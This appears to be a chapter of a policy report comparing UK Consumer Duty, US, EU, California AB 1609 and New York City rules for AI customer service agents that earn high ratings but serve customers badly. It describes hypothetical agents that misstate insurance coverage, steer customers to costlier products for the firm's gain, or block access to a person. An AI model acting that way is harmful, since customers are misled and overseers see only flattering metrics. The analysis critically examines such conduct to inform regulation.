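The table applies six sets of rules to an AI service agent that has excellent ratings but serves customers badly.

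| Rules | What the firm must show | Would the agent breach them? | Must the firm look for poor outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Consumer Duty | Customers get good outcomes | Probably | Yes |
| US best-interest rule for brokers | Each recommendation was in the customer's interest at the time | Yes, if it recommended unsuitable investments | No, but it must supervise recommendations |
| US state insurance guidance on AI | The insurer controls and tests its AI | It would breach the underlying law if it misdescribed policies | It should test for errors |
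| EU rules on distance sales of financial services | Customers got an adequate explanation and could ask for a person | Only if its explanations were inadequate | No |
| California's AB 1609 | Customers could reach a person | No | No |
| New York City's proposed rule | Customers could get help, usually from a person | Perhaps, if it kept giving wrong answers | No explicit duty |

### The Consumer Duty

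The Duty took effect in July 2023, and a year later for products that firms had stopped selling. It sets four outcomes for retail customers:

- **Products and services:** firms sell people products designed for their needs.
- **Price and value:** the price is fair for what the customer gets.
- **Consumer understanding:** customers have the right information, at the right time, to make a decision.
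- **Consumer support:** customers can get help, use what they bought and leave without unreasonable barriers.

The FCA's *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* explains how firms should monitor these outcomes. They must identify customers who are getting poor outcomes, work out why and deal with the cause. They must also check whether some groups, such as vulnerable customers, do worse than others. At least once a year, each firm's board must review the results and agree what to change. The FCA can ask for the board's report and the data behind it.

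The travel insurer from the earlier example would very probably breach the Duty if its agent told customers that their policy covered an illness it excluded. Those customers would not have the right information to make a decision, however highly they rated the chat. The insurer would also have to look for such errors, because it must monitor whether customers are properly informed. The guidance suggests analysing declined claims and watching for unusually low numbers of claims. Such checks might have exposed the mis-selling of payment protection insurance sooner.

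A firm cannot pass this responsibility to a supplier. If a bank buys its agent from a vendor that charges per resolution, the bank still has to check that customers get the support they need, and can't rely on the vendor's resolution rate alone.

The Duty can also address harm that customers may not notice, such as a poor savings rate. The FCA's *Consumer Duty* (2026), a consultation paper, estimates that the regulator's use of the Duty has led to an extra £4 billion a year in interest on easy-access savings. But this is the FCA's own estimate, and pressure from the regulator may have mattered more than firms' monitoring.

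### Can a firm rely on satisfaction data?

The FCA allows firms to use ratings, but not to treat them as proof of good outcomes. Its guidance lists satisfaction surveys and net promoter scores among 11 types of data that firms could use to monitor customer support. The FCA also warns that customers don't always report problems. In a 2022 survey by the Institute of Customer Service, which covered only problems that customers had noticed, 18.6% of bank and building society customers who had experienced a problem did not report it, and neither did 17.5% of insurance customers.

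In recent reviews, the FCA criticises several shortcuts similar to relying on ratings. Its *Consumer understanding* (2026), which included a survey of 38 firms, found that several firms treated sales figures or a lack of complaints as evidence that customers understood a product. The FCA says this "does not provide reliable assurance".

It preferred direct tests. One firm revised its communications until a sample of vulnerable customers could recall at least 80% of the key points. A smaller firm phoned customers after a sale to check that they knew their monthly payments, how long the contract lasted and what to do if they fell behind.

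The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (July 2026) makes the general point that collecting data does not by itself show that customers are getting good outcomes. The review drew on board reports and a survey of 56 firms. It criticised firms that used activity measures, such as conversion rates (the share of potential customers who buy), as a proxy for outcomes. One firm did better by combining customer feedback and complaints with performance data and tests of outcomes.

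One of the review's examples of good practice is less convincing. A firm introduced an in-app chat service, then added AI to direct customers to the right team and flag signs of vulnerability. Over six months, average response times fell from 22 hours to under two minutes for first responses, and from four days to under three hours for resolutions. That is an improvement for someone who needs help quickly. But the figures don't show whether customers got correct answers, and an agent that confidently gave wrong answers could have achieved the same times.

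Some of the FCA's other examples do include ratings. In a review of 180 firms' first annual board reports under the Duty, the FCA approved of a retail bank that presented net promoter scores alongside fee complaints and customers' views of its value compared with competitors. The review also found firms whose conclusions contradicted their data. One described its work for vulnerable customers in detail, although by its own figures fewer than half of them were getting good outcomes.

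### What insurers were monitoring

Insurers had trouble with the new requirement at first. In December 2023, the FCA asked 20 larger insurance firms for their latest board or committee reports. It found that many firms were monitoring whether staff had completed a process instead of what had happened to customers. For example, firms reported how many assessments of a product's value were overdue. A firm with few overdue assessments could still be selling products that are poor value.

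Some reports left out loss ratios, the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims. This was a serious gap because a low ratio can reveal poor value even when customers are content. Most firms were reviewing their communications, but only a few clearly monitored whether customers had the information they needed to make good decisions. Few could show that monitoring had led them to improve outcomes.

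The review listed customer feedback among the useful sources of data, along with complaints, quality checks and product performance, and did not single out satisfaction scores. The FCA says inadequate monitoring doesn't necessarily cause poor outcomes, but a firm needs monitoring to find and correct them. An insurer could therefore fall short of the Duty's monitoring rules even if its agent was treating customers well.

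These reports came only months after the Duty took effect, so insurers may have improved since. But the July 2026 review found similar weaknesses across a range of financial firms, so requiring firms to look for poor outcomes doesn't guarantee that they will check the right things.

### AI and the Duty

The FCA applies its existing rules to AI, and said in September 2025 that it did not plan to introduce extra regulations for the technology. When it published the Mills Review in July 2026, it called relying on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime "critical" to keeping pace with change. The Senior Managers Regime makes individual executives accountable for their part of the business.

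Mills found this framework broadly sound but expected it to come under strain as AI systems act more independently. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman says both regimes will stay unchanged but expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI. The FCA also planned to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026 and to review which activities it regulates. The FCA's review matters because a bank's own agent is clearly subject to the Duty, but a general AI assistant that gives similar guidance may not be.

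The Duty doesn't specify how to test an agent, so what firms must show depends largely on what the FCA accepts as evidence. If it accepts response times and satisfaction scores, the travel insurer could satisfy the FCA without checking its agent's answers.

### Suitable advice in the United States

US rules on investment advice focus on the recommendation itself. Regulation Best Interest, which took effect in 2020, requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when recommending securities. A broker must consider the investment's risks, rewards and costs, as well as the customer's circumstances. Investment advisers have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the client's interests first.

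An agent that steered customers towards more expensive funds to earn its firm more money would probably breach these rules, even if the customers were grateful. But regulators judge a broker's recommendation by what was knowable at the time, not by how the investment later performed. This protects brokers from blame for bad luck. It also means a broker generally doesn't have to monitor the customer's account afterwards unless it has agreed to. An adviser with a continuing relationship does have that duty.

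Brokers must still have policies designed to ensure that their recommendations comply with the rules. A firm using an AI agent would therefore need to review the agent's advice, but would not have to measure how much money customers had years later.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, issued a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and many states have adopted it. The bulletin tells insurers to keep a written programme for managing their AI systems, including those they buy from vendors, and to test for errors and unfair discrimination. It also states that existing insurance law applies to decisions made with AI.

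State laws already prohibit insurers from misrepresenting what a policy covers, so the false answers from the travel insurer's agent would violate these laws too. Testing should reveal those answers, but only if the insurer compares them with the policy. The bulletin doesn't require the insurer to track customers until they make a claim.

### The right to reach a person

In *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that banks' chatbots could give wrong information or trap customers in loops with no way to reach a person, and that firms could break federal law as a result. The report created no new rules, and the bureau has since become much less active. In May 2025, it withdrew 67 guidance documents on various subjects.

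California's AB 1609 takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These businesses must not present a chatbot as human and must let customers ask for a person during regular business hours.

After a request, the business must make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to offer an appointment within one business day. Once connected, customers should not wait more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but customers cannot sue under the law. Hospitals are exempt when they communicate about care, billing or insurance.

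The law does little about an agent that customers like but should not trust. The travel insurer could comply fully without checking its agent's answers, even if the agent said yes to every customer. An earlier draft required firms to have a complaints process for customers who couldn't reach a person, but the final law does not.

AB 1609 should still restrain firms that optimise for a high self-service rate, because an agent that ignores requests to speak to a person would raise that rate but put the firm at risk of a penalty.

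New York City's proposed rule goes further in one respect. The city's consumer protection agency proposed it on October 20, 2026, according to *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026). The rule would cover phone menus as well as AI, and businesses would have to tell customers at the start that they are dealing with a machine. A business that promises customer service would be engaging in a deceptive practice if it unreasonably kept sending people to irrelevant menus or if it gave them unresponsive or wrong information.

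Because the rule refers to erroneous information, it could apply to the travel insurer's agent even if customers were satisfied. It is unclear how often an agent would have to be wrong for the rule to apply, and Brinsa does not describe any duty to check the agent's answers. The city would presume that a business was breaking the rule if it gave customers no way to reach a person, but the business could try to rebut this. When staff are unavailable or the queue is unreasonably long, the business could offer an alternative such as an email address or a callback.

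### Disclosure in the EU and New York

EU rules cover both disclosure of AI and access to a person. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required that people be told when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act's stricter requirements are aimed at uses such as credit scoring and life and health insurance pricing, not ordinary customer service.

Directive 2023/2673, which has applied since June 2026, covers financial contracts that customers enter into at a distance, such as online. Firms must explain the contract adequately. If they use a chatbot or similar tool to do so, the customer can ask to speak to a person before signing and, in justified cases, afterwards. A firm could meet both requirements even if its agent recommended a needlessly expensive product.

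Other EU laws come closer to requiring a good outcome. Investment advice must be suitable, and an insurance policy must match the customer's demands and needs. A policy that excludes the illness the customer asked about would probably fail that test. Insurers must also review their products regularly, which could reveal a policy that rarely pays out. But a product review may not reveal that an AI agent is misdescribing a good policy.

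US regulators are also concerned about steering. PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026) reports that New York regulators want to know who is paying when AI assistants recommend credit cards and bank accounts. The best-interest rule for brokers does not cover these products because they are not securities.

An inquiry can uncover payments that customers would never see in a chat. Disclosing the payments to customers might achieve less, since disclosure did little to stop steering in Salvi's ebook experiment or among Indian life insurance agents.

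### Objections about cost and control

Firms' strongest complaints about the California law concerned an earlier draft, which required them to connect customers to a person within five minutes. In CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), business groups including three insurance trade associations argued that companies would need dozens of call centres and would raise prices or lay off staff to cover the cost. They also warned that time limits would rush employees through delicate work. For instance, when a caller claims to be the executor of a dead customer's pension, checking too quickly could let a fraudster take the money.

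The letter argues that the limits were unnecessary because "Businesses do not want dissatisfied customers." This is reasonable for long waits, which customers notice and resent, but it doesn't apply to bad advice that leaves customers satisfied.

Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) also called the five-minute limit too rigid. Lobbyists at one point asked for up to an hour, according to GovTech. The final law addresses many of these objections. It allows 15 minutes or an appointment, accepts commercially reasonable efforts and excuses firms for events beyond their control. A company without a phone line doesn't have to open one, as long as customers can promptly reach a person some other way.

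Control is harder to establish under the Consumer Duty, because several firms may affect the same outcome. For example, a fund manager may have little influence over what a bank's AI agent tells customers about the manager's fund. Some firms have asked the FCA to exempt wholesale businesses, which deal mainly with other firms. In its consultation paper, the FCA accepts that firms have sometimes applied the Duty too widely, at unnecessary cost. It proposes to match each firm's responsibilities to its role and its ability to influence outcomes, and expects to make any new rules in early 2027.

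The FCA rejected making only the customer-facing firm responsible, because it thinks this would weaken accountability elsewhere. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) says that regulators are reportedly examining whether banks' liability policies for AI agents are unfair.

The objection about control is much weaker when it concerns what a firm's own agent says. An insurer can't stop its customers from falling ill abroad, but it can check whether the agent described the exclusion correctly. A firm can also monitor later results without being liable for all of them. In its guidance, the FCA accepts that customer support will sometimes go wrong, and expects the firm to deal with the problem promptly and compensate customers where appropriate.
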